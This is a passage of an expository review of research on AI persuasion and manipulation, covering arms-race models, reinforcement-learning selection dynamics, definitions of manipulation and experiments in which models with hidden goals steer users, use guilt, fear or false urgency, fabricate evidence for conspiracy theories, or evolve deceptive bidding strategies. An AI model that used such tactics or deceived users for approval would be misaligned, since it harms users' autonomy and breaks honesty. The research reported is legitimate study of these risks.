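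In finite populations, where players copy others who do better, one strategy eventually takes over on each side. The side that adapts more slowly usually wins, because the faster side commits first and the slower side can then exploit it. This seems to contradict Noble's finding that slow receivers are easier to manipulate. One likely reason is that Vieira and Fontanari's players can only copy strategies still in use, so the faster side cannot recover one it has lost. Noble's agents also mutate, which keeps producing new strategies. Language models can always produce new wording, so Noble's game is probably closer to their situation. In the coin game, a receiver who knows that the sender is lying knows which side came up. Disbelief helps less outside the game, because a user who disbelieves a chatbot's medical advice still doesn't know what to take.

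### How quickly training selects senders

Training can change a sender much faster than people usually learn to resist it. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, some copies of the model came to follow almost all of the user's wrong hints within 100 updates, in a run that used only 1,600 questions. Feedback from people is slower to collect but still cheap. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with a model and then report what they believed.

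How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on how common it is to begin with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to describe this. Let *π* be the share of a model's answers that show some behaviour and *L* the logarithm of its odds, *π*/(1 − *π*). During reinforcement learning,

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κηgπ*(1 − *π*)

Here *g* is how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations, and *κη* is a learning constant. With that constant fitted to one training run, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in reward across 318 runs.

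If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in half of all answers initially gains about 25 times as fast, on this scale, as one that appears in 1% of them, because training can reward a behaviour only when the model produces it. Models learn flattery and false urgency from human writing, so training on user approval could probably amplify these quickly, while a completely new trick would start slowly.

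In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a mathematical account of how training makes traits more or less common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will be rewarded and aiming for it. This is because training can reinforce a general strategy on every task, but reinforces a narrow habit only on the kind of task it helps with. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reasoning about what will be rewarded take over, however rare it is at the start.

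If that is right, training on the approval of many kinds of user might produce a model that looks for whatever each user will approve of. Users who learned to resist one approach would then meet another. The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that snapshots of OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to the grader's preferences as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

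Models can also change their strategy without further training, by rewriting their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for work in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chose between bidders based only on their statements. After one session, the models reflected on it and revised their strategies. Where the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max won 12% of the time before its revision and 56% afterwards, and it made more false claims. The researchers found that deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones did, which fits the prediction that selection favours general strategies.

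The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that deception emerged as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". Each bidder (the manipulator, in Krebs and Dawkins's terms) revised its strategy only once, and the client (the mind-reader) never found out how the work turned out, so it had no chance to become sceptical. A test of stability would need a client that learns from its losses and a few honest bidders competing against a population of liars. The first round of bidding also suggests that more lying is not always more persuasive. Permission to deceive increased every model's share of deceptive statements, but no model won more than 12% of the time.

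### Why people may be hard to manipulate

Humans may already have evolved some resistance to manipulation. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that our ancestors were under strong selection both to manipulate others and to avoid being manipulated. Any simple trick that reliably made people act against their interests would have helped its users, and people who fell for it would have left fewer descendants. An untrusted stranger should therefore have few easy ways left to change what someone does in a short conversation.

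The essay offers some modern evidence for this. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The CIA's MKUltra programme had little success in developing extreme methods of manipulation, although the essay notes that the programme may have been badly run.

The argument covers short conversations with people one has no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably influence people much more, but each person has only so many hours to spend on others, a limit that AI companions don't share. The essay describes a companion that, after some months, affects a user's opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. It also describes an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters, which the user then trusts on questions she cannot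 check. The essay gives each of these a 30% chance of becoming possible well before AI can plan strategically over long periods, but calls the numbers "very made-up". It gives a 15% chance to an AI that could win the trust of half the people it spoke to, even after they were warned that it might be lying.

These exceptions resemble the first row in the table of Noble's results, where receivers have another reason to respond readily. People need company and advice, and someone who refused to trust anybody would lose both, so evolution could not simply make people sceptical of everyone who is friendly or useful.

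Resistance to persuasion also gives little protection against sycophancy, because the user already agrees with what the model tells him. According to the essay, training on naive customer feedback can be expected to produce sycophancy.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were familiar with and used regularly. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first kept the normal chatbot. The second got a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.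 The third used the normal chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |
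| Increase in the belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The shift from stealth persuasion was barely statistically significant, and the one-point change in support was not. The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues chose it because it relates to everyday topics such as work and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the stealth group had encountered it after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the service, but 40% of the stealth group still never saw basic income mentioned.

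Lack of exposure does not fully explain the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive a persuasive message at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. They also used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. A few persuasive sentences in a conversation about something else may just have little effect.

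Surveys in each of the first seven weeks found no detectable effect and no upward trend. The effect at the end was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous day, and 0.059 among those who had done so within the previous week. This would fit an influence that fades quickly, but the researchers chose these groups after seeing the data, and the people in them may have differed in other ways.

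The stealth group showed early signs of what Krebs and Dawkins would call resistance. They rated the chatbot as more biased than the first group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages, so their suspicion had not yet changed how they used it.

A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise political subjects more often or argue harder, and Velez and colleagues point out that either would be easier to notice. Outside auditors could also detect a hidden instruction by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and comparing its answers. But training on user approval may encourage subtlety. When the researchers had a reward model score stealth and overt replies to the same opening messages, the stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

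Unlike a sender in an arms race, the one in the experiment could not adapt. Its instructions stayed the same for eight weeks, and nobody trained it to find out which arguments worked. People in the stealth group had on average only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, too few to resemble a relationship with a companion. They also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more careful than ordinary users. The results therefore support the view that brief, hidden persuasion is difficult, but they do not test the exceptions in *Risks from AI persuasion*.

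The overt conversation fits less easily with the view that manipulation is influence people would resist if they recognised it. People could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still changed their minds. Its arguments may have been good. But people can recognise that a chatbot has a motive without knowing which facts it has left out, and one conversation gives them little time to learn.

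### Telling people how the influence works

Researchers can tell people what a sender is doing instead of waiting for them to work it out. This allows a disclosure test of whether the influence would survive if the receiver knew its method and motive. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a related rule of thumb. Under this rule, it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or in a way it expects the person would be upset to learn about.

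During a conversation, a model can more easily consider whether it would be comfortable disclosing its influence, and whether the person would be upset to learn of it, than what the person would go on to believe. But the answers can differ. A patient might be annoyed to learn that a chatbot had softened bad news for her and still believe all of it. A model that saw nothing wrong with flattery would be comfortable disclosing it, so the comfort test depends on the model already having good standards.

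Telling people only that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Most people believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the arguments changed their views.

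A warning about motives works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political subject with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. Without the warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 toward the model's position. The warning reduced that shift by about 48%.

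In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the model would argue for. This more specific warning did not work significantly better than the general one, so people may need only a reminder that a model's arguments can serve an aim. The warnings also did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall. Together with Gallegos and colleagues' result, these findings suggest that resistance depends more on knowing the sender's aim than on knowing that the sender is a machine, although one study used written messages and the other conversations.

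Half of the influence in these conversations survived the warning, but this doesn't show how much of it was honest. Some of what survived could have come from misleading claims that people could not detect, and some of what disappeared could have come from sound arguments that they now discounted. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say that future work should look for ways to make people more discerning and not just more sceptical. Giving the same warning before accurate advice and before misleading advice could test whether disclosure reveals manipulation. If it does, the warning should weaken the misleading advice much more.

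Even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave some cases unsettled. A man who distrusts all machines might ignore good medical advice after learning that it came from a chatbot, but that would not make the advice manipulative. A lonely user might know that her companion's developer trained it to keep her talking, understand exactly how it does so, and still stay up until three in the morning talking to it.

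## The view that manipulation is a matter of how influence works on the mind

On a fifth view, influence is manipulative if it affects a person's beliefs or choices through a bad psychological process, regardless of who benefits. The lonely user who talks to her AI companion until three in the morning may not believe anything false, and she already knows how it keeps her there. If it is manipulating her, the reason must be how it influences her, for instance by making her feel guilty about logging off.

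### Reasons and evidence, or biases and misrepresentation

Most people who test AI systems for manipulation begin with this view. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, experts often contrast manipulation with "rational persuasion", which uses honest, rational arguments so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. Manipulation influences people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The review also reports that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

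El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adapted the contrast from philosophy and bioethics. They call an AI system's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to have the same effects, but

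1. by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and
2. in ways likely to undermine the person's decision-making.

The second condition matters because mental shortcuts often work well. Most patients trust doctors without checking their reasoning, and are usually right to. An assistant that quotes a real specialist relies on this shortcut without making the patient's decision any worse, while one that invents a specialist abuses it. Sound reasoning is not always enough for rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues consider an argument closer to manipulation if it uses technical language the listener can't follow.

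They also distinguish between harm caused by the process of influence and harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even if it leads to a good decision, although they allow that other considerations can outweigh this harm. Rational persuasion can have a bad outcome, as when good arguments convince someone to serve a nutritious meal to a child who turns out to be allergic to it.

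Developers usually focus on outcomes, but these depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore recommend looking for manipulative methods as well. A tester can find guilt trips and false claims in a model's replies before anyone acts on them.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, adopt the same distinction but doubt that the boundary is always clear, since a sender can build a case by selecting which facts to mention.

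Researchers also disagree about whether a hidden aim is enough to make influence manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, and the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a lack of full awareness essential. El-Sayed and colleagues leave covertness out of their definition and note that the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to it. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own brand of boots, and the assistant does so with true facts and sound reasons. If a hidden aim is enough, this is manipulation, because the customer doesn't know about the instruction. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition it is rational persuasion, unless the choice of facts amounts to misrepresentation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found that notions of manipulation also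 vary in how they treat incentives, intent and harm.

### Three routes to manipulation

Kenton and colleagues divide the bad routes into the three below. They call a model's message manipulative if the person's response results from at least one of these routes and, as in their definition of deception, benefits the model. Each route comes from a philosophical account of manipulation that seemed incomplete on its own.

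| Route | Example | Problem if this were the whole definition |
|---|---|---|
| The message bypasses rational deliberation | A shop's assistant keeps up a stream of excited messages so that a customer never stops to compare prices | It is unclear what counts as bypassing deliberation |
| The person adopts a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion | A chatbot makes a user doubt his own sound judgement so that he will rely on its advice | It may leave out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail |
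| The person is under pressure, because the model imposes a cost for refusing | A companion threatens to stop talking unless the user subscribes | It leaves out tricks |

The benefit condition narrows this broad definition. If flattery had spread through training by accident, as agreement with wrong hints did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment, and earned the model no reward, Kenton and colleagues would have to class it as an error. El-Sayed and colleagues, who include Kenton, have no such condition, so flattery can count as manipulation whether it was rewarded or spread by accident.

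The philosopher Anne Barnhill adds a different restriction to the second route, which is that the faulty mental state is typically not in the person's best interests. Kenton and colleagues leave this out because they want to know about every case, including those that benefit the person.

### Responses that evolved for something else

In biology, the counterpart of a bad route is coercion that exploits a response that evolved for another purpose. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, often those of reed warblers, and the cuckoo chick pushes out the warblers' own eggs or young. It then begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers bring it roughly as much food as they would several chicks of their own. Warblers evolved to feed begging chicks in their nests because those chicks were usually their offspring.

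Flattery from a chatbot works in a similar way. People probably respond warmly to praise because it often comes from someone who knows them and wishes them well. A chatbot's praise for a poem can produce the same warmth even if the chatbot would have praised any poem. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research from 1997 in which praise and flattery from a computer sometimes gave people a better opinion of the interaction. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) describes chatbots that appeal to guilt, the fear of missing out and the tendency to do what others do. These responses also make sense for people who depend on one another and compete for limited supplies.

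False urgency fits the parallel less well. A customer who believes that only two pairs of boots are left is reasoning well when she hurries. The number is false, so functional deception already covers the case. Urgency is closer to flattery when it works without a false belief, as when a countdown clock makes her hurry even though she suspects it is fake.

People can also have a trick explained to them. A warbler can't, and it keeps feeding the cuckoo chick even when the chick has grown much larger than its foster parents. The warblers also lose their brood, whereas someone who enjoys a chatbot's compliments may lose nothing.

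A more serious difficulty is that people developed nearly all their responses to language by dealing with other people, so a chatbot that gives a sound argument exploits an older response in much the same sense as one that flatters. To separate the two cases, the view must also require that the response misfires. The warblers feed the wrong chick, and the poet becomes more confident although his poem is no better than he thought. This requirement is close to Kenton and colleagues' second route, a faulty mental state.

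### DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, examined whether changes in people's views accompany manipulative methods. (This is a different study from the one on relationship advice by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues.) The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India), covering public policy, investment and health supplements.

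Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated their support for a policy, for instance, or divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- The first group read cards that favoured one side.
- The second group talked to a model with a hidden instruction to argue for one side, but not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
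- The third group talked to a model with a hidden goal and an explicit instruction to use manipulative tactics.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges, and everyone then gave their view again. People who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. Anyone else counted as having a stronger view if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards the favoured end of the scale, for example from 40 to 20 when that end was 0.

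The researchers also gave people two chances to act in each subject area. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaigning organisation. In the finance experiments, they could ask to speak to an adviser and invest a bonus in the funds they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up part of a bonus to try the supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were made up, but participants learned this only at the end.

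The percentages below, worked out from the study's counts, combine the three countries.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view became stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view became stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
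| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: view became stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effects were largest in finance. The odds of changing sides there were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards, and 3.1 times as high with the model that had only a hidden goal. In policy, both models made people more likely to sign the petition, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject. The health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group,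 were also unusually persuasive.

Results from one country often did not hold in another. People in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, people in India were more likely to act, even though their views had strengthened less.

### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure the process, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model read the replies in the policy conversations and look for eight tactics:

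- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- attacks on an out-group
- doubt about other people and institutions
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a hidden goal. Fear, guilt and attacks on an out-group were the most common tactics. In simulated conversations, where a language model played the user, 22.3% of the tested model's replies contained a tactic when it had a hidden goal, compared with 1.9% when it was told only to help the user decide. A goal therefore seems to lead a model to use some manipulative tactics even when nobody asks for them.

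These counts depend on a language model's judgments, which varied in reliability. The model was right on about 95% of clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it matched human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult examples. Experts agreed with the model more than with lay raters, but that agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The tactics were not reliably associated with effects on people. In policy, the share of replies that contained a tactic more than tripled when the AI was instructed to manipulate, yet the instruction had no significant effect on people's views or actions compared with a hidden goal alone. Results also varied by tactic. People changed their views less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No tactic was significantly associated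 with what people did.

Such correlations can't establish causes, because the model may have appealed to guilt or fear when someone was already resisting its arguments. And outside policy, the instruction to manipulate did strengthen more views in finance and health, and it led more people to change sides in health. Akbulut and colleagues did not count tactics in those conversations, so we don't know whether the tactics were responsible.

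None of this refutes the idea that manipulation is a matter of method, since a guilt trip can be wrong whether or not it works. But El-Sayed and colleagues also expected bad methods to lead to bad outcomes, and the policy results give little support to that. The study could not fully test it, because it measured how much people were influenced, not whether they ended up with a worse choice. In the finance experiments, for example, a sensible person could have preferred either fund.

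### A trial with harmful options

In the trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary situations involving either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation came with one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price and continuing fees. For emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

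Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated them again. One version of the model had instructions to help. A second had a hidden target and earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A third had the same target and a list of established psychological tactics.

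| Outcome | Neutral model | Hidden target | Hidden target and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the first neutral figure as 35.8%, which would make the effect on purchases smaller but still large.)

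Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to drive harmful decisions. The design doesn't quite support this, because both manipulative versions, with and without a ready-made list of tactics, also received the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that went with them. The trial does show that the list had little additional effect.

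The version with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics. In the emotional conversations, 45.8% of its replies tried to induce pleasure, while only 5.1% used a guilt trip. Most participants found it helpful. Only 9.7% of those in the emotional conversations mentioned, without being asked, that it might have an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% in the purchase conversations. DeepMind's eight tactics don't include flattery or charm, so a tester who looked only for those eight would have missed much of what this model did.

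The participants had nothing at stake, though, and the products had no brand names or real reviews to check. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to influence. Some participants moved to a harmful option even with the neutral model, which had instructions to help them.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law requires both a bad route and a bad outcome. Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists uses of AI that the law bans outright, and the first is the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique also meets three further conditions:

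1. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

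An assistant that lies about how many boots are left uses a deceptive technique, but overpaying for boots is hardly significant harm. Consumer law may still forbid the lie. A chatbot that used false urgency to sell someone a dangerous weight-loss drug could fall under the ban. A chatbot that used accurate information and sound arguments to sell the same person the drug would not, however badly the drug harmed them.

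Requiring harm keeps the law from covering trivial cases, but it also makes the law hard to use as a standard for testing models before release. Akbulut and colleagues point out that experimenters can't ethically cause significant harm to measure it. They add that slight harm to each person may amount to serious harm across a society. Their experiments therefore looked for manipulative tactics and small changes in belief and behaviour.

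The bans on manipulation have applied since 2 February 2025, according to a timeline from FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed other parts of the Act. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two practices to the eight that Article 5 already banned. The new bans, one of which concerns non-consensual intimate material, apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

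### Graphic smoking warnings

Many countries require cigarette packets to carry photographs of diseased lungs or rotting teeth. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby argued in 2012 that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking bypass rational decision-making, although it is not obvious that they are manipulative. If they do bypass it, defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason seems to count a true warning that may save lives as manipulation.

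Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition covers such images when the response benefits the model. They would rather detect every such case and then decide which to prevent, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. This is consistent, but it postpones the problem, because a detector that flagged both health warnings and scams would need a second criterion to tell them apart.

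El-Sayed and colleagues hold that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, which offers a way to avoid counting the warnings as manipulation. Someone who can recite the risks of smoking but has never felt any fear of them may understand them less well than someone who has seen the photograph. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates a real danger or invents one, so an accurate smoking warning would not be manipulative by their definition.

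This answer seems right about smoking, but it means an evaluator has to know the facts to judge whether the emotion a message provokes fits them. Whether the message works through emotion no longer matters. For example, a genuine photograph of a very rare side effect could frighten people far more than the risk justifies. Researchers could check for this by asking people to estimate the risk before and after they see the photograph.

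Some of DeepMind's eight tactics lack this safeguard. The definition of pressure to conform, for instance, does not require exaggeration. An assistant might therefore count as manipulative if it accurately told a smoker that most of his friends had quit and urged him to join them, even though the photograph did not count as manipulative.

### Fiction

A sad story plays on its readers' emotions, and many jokes depend on a false belief that lasts until the punchline. Such stories and jokes can meet Kenton and colleagues' definition if the model telling them earns reward when users enjoy them. Kenton and colleagues call this breadth a notable downside, but say that some of these cases may not count if the model makes clear that it is providing entertainment.

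That reply works well for jokes, because a listener who knows a joke is coming has agreed to be misled for a few seconds. El-Sayed and colleagues' second condition works better for stories. A ghost story that frightens a reader without making any of her decisions worse is not manipulative. If an assistant for a burglar-alarm company told her an equally frightening story about a break-in just before quoting a price, the story could be manipulative even if she knew it was fiction.

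A label is least useful when the user takes part in the story. Someone who knows that her AI companion is a fictional character may still feel guilty when it begs her not to leave.

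## Whether people end up better informed when AI changes their minds

Experiments published since 2025 have found little sign that true claims are reliably more persuasive than false ones, so an AI system's influence can count as honest under one of the main views of honest influence but not under another. If truth did have that advantage, these views would seldom disagree, because people would gain on average by listening to the system, it would rarely benefit from a false belief, and its most effective method would be to present good evidence.

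### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100, and then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. Fact-checking software classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, so a model that argued for one was nearly always misleading people.

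The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the model's supporting claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

| Experiment and model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
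| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o moved people about as far toward believing a theory as away from it. Its standard safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. However, large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

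People also preferred the model that misled them, so a developer who judged the models by user approval would have picked the wrong one. In the first experiment, people rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people whose model argued against the theory. Results were similar in the second experiment, though the difference in trust fell just short of statistical significance. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model arguing against the theory seemed more adversarial because it had to contradict something people already half believed.

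### Requiring accuracy and correcting afterwards

In the third experiment, telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it about the same. One reason is that the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points.

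When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. It persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice known as paltering. Each claim could pass a fact-check even though the conclusion was false. Participants in the second and third experiments were recruited separately, so the 64% figure is weaker evidence than a comparison within a single randomised trial.

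A rough calculation of the value of heeding the AI assumes that all the theories are false and that a point of movement counts equally in either direction. On those assumptions, talking to standard GPT-4o brings people closer to the truth on average only if it argues for the theory in fewer than about 52% of conversations (12.9 / 24.8). The accuracy instruction raises that limit to about 71%.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved as if it had such an instruction. It complied with only 21% of requests to promote a theory and argued against the theory in most of the other conversations. People assigned to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it 14 points less. Only 3.6% of the model's claims in those conversations were false. Developers can therefore build a capable model that favours the truth, but the other three models in this experiment did not favour it.

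Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a warning that the AI might have used false information, and they talked to a second model that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief in it stayed lower. So the corrections did not just push people back towards their original opinions. But few people misled by a chatbot can expect a correction within minutes from a model that has the whole transcript.

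The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After hearing the case against it, the share who would publicly post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Hearing the case for it had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, which had moved private belief by more than 20 points, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues point to the reputation people can lose by sharing falsehoods. If that is the explanation, the threat of a penalty for false signals made people more careful as senders than they had been as receivers. However, the posts were imaginary, so nobody's reputation was at risk.

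### More claims, less accuracy

Conspiracy theories are unusual in being mostly false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary political questions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults each discuss one of 707 issues with a model, and used software to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The software's ratings agreed closely with fact-checkers' ratings of a sample.

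The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Instructing them to rely on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, more than seven other instructions, including ones to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. A plain instruction to be persuasive shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point on average.

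The claims were accurate 81% of the time overall, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
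| The prompt asks for facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Training on transcripts of successful persuasion (open models) | No significant change | +4.9 |
| The prompt asks a Llama model to fabricate information | No significant change | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that falsehoods were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. A model made to produce many facts apparently runs short of accurate ones. Similarly, in the fourth conspiracy experiment, Claude made the fewest false claims of the three compliant models and had the largest effect when promoting a theory, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

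The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Among open models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

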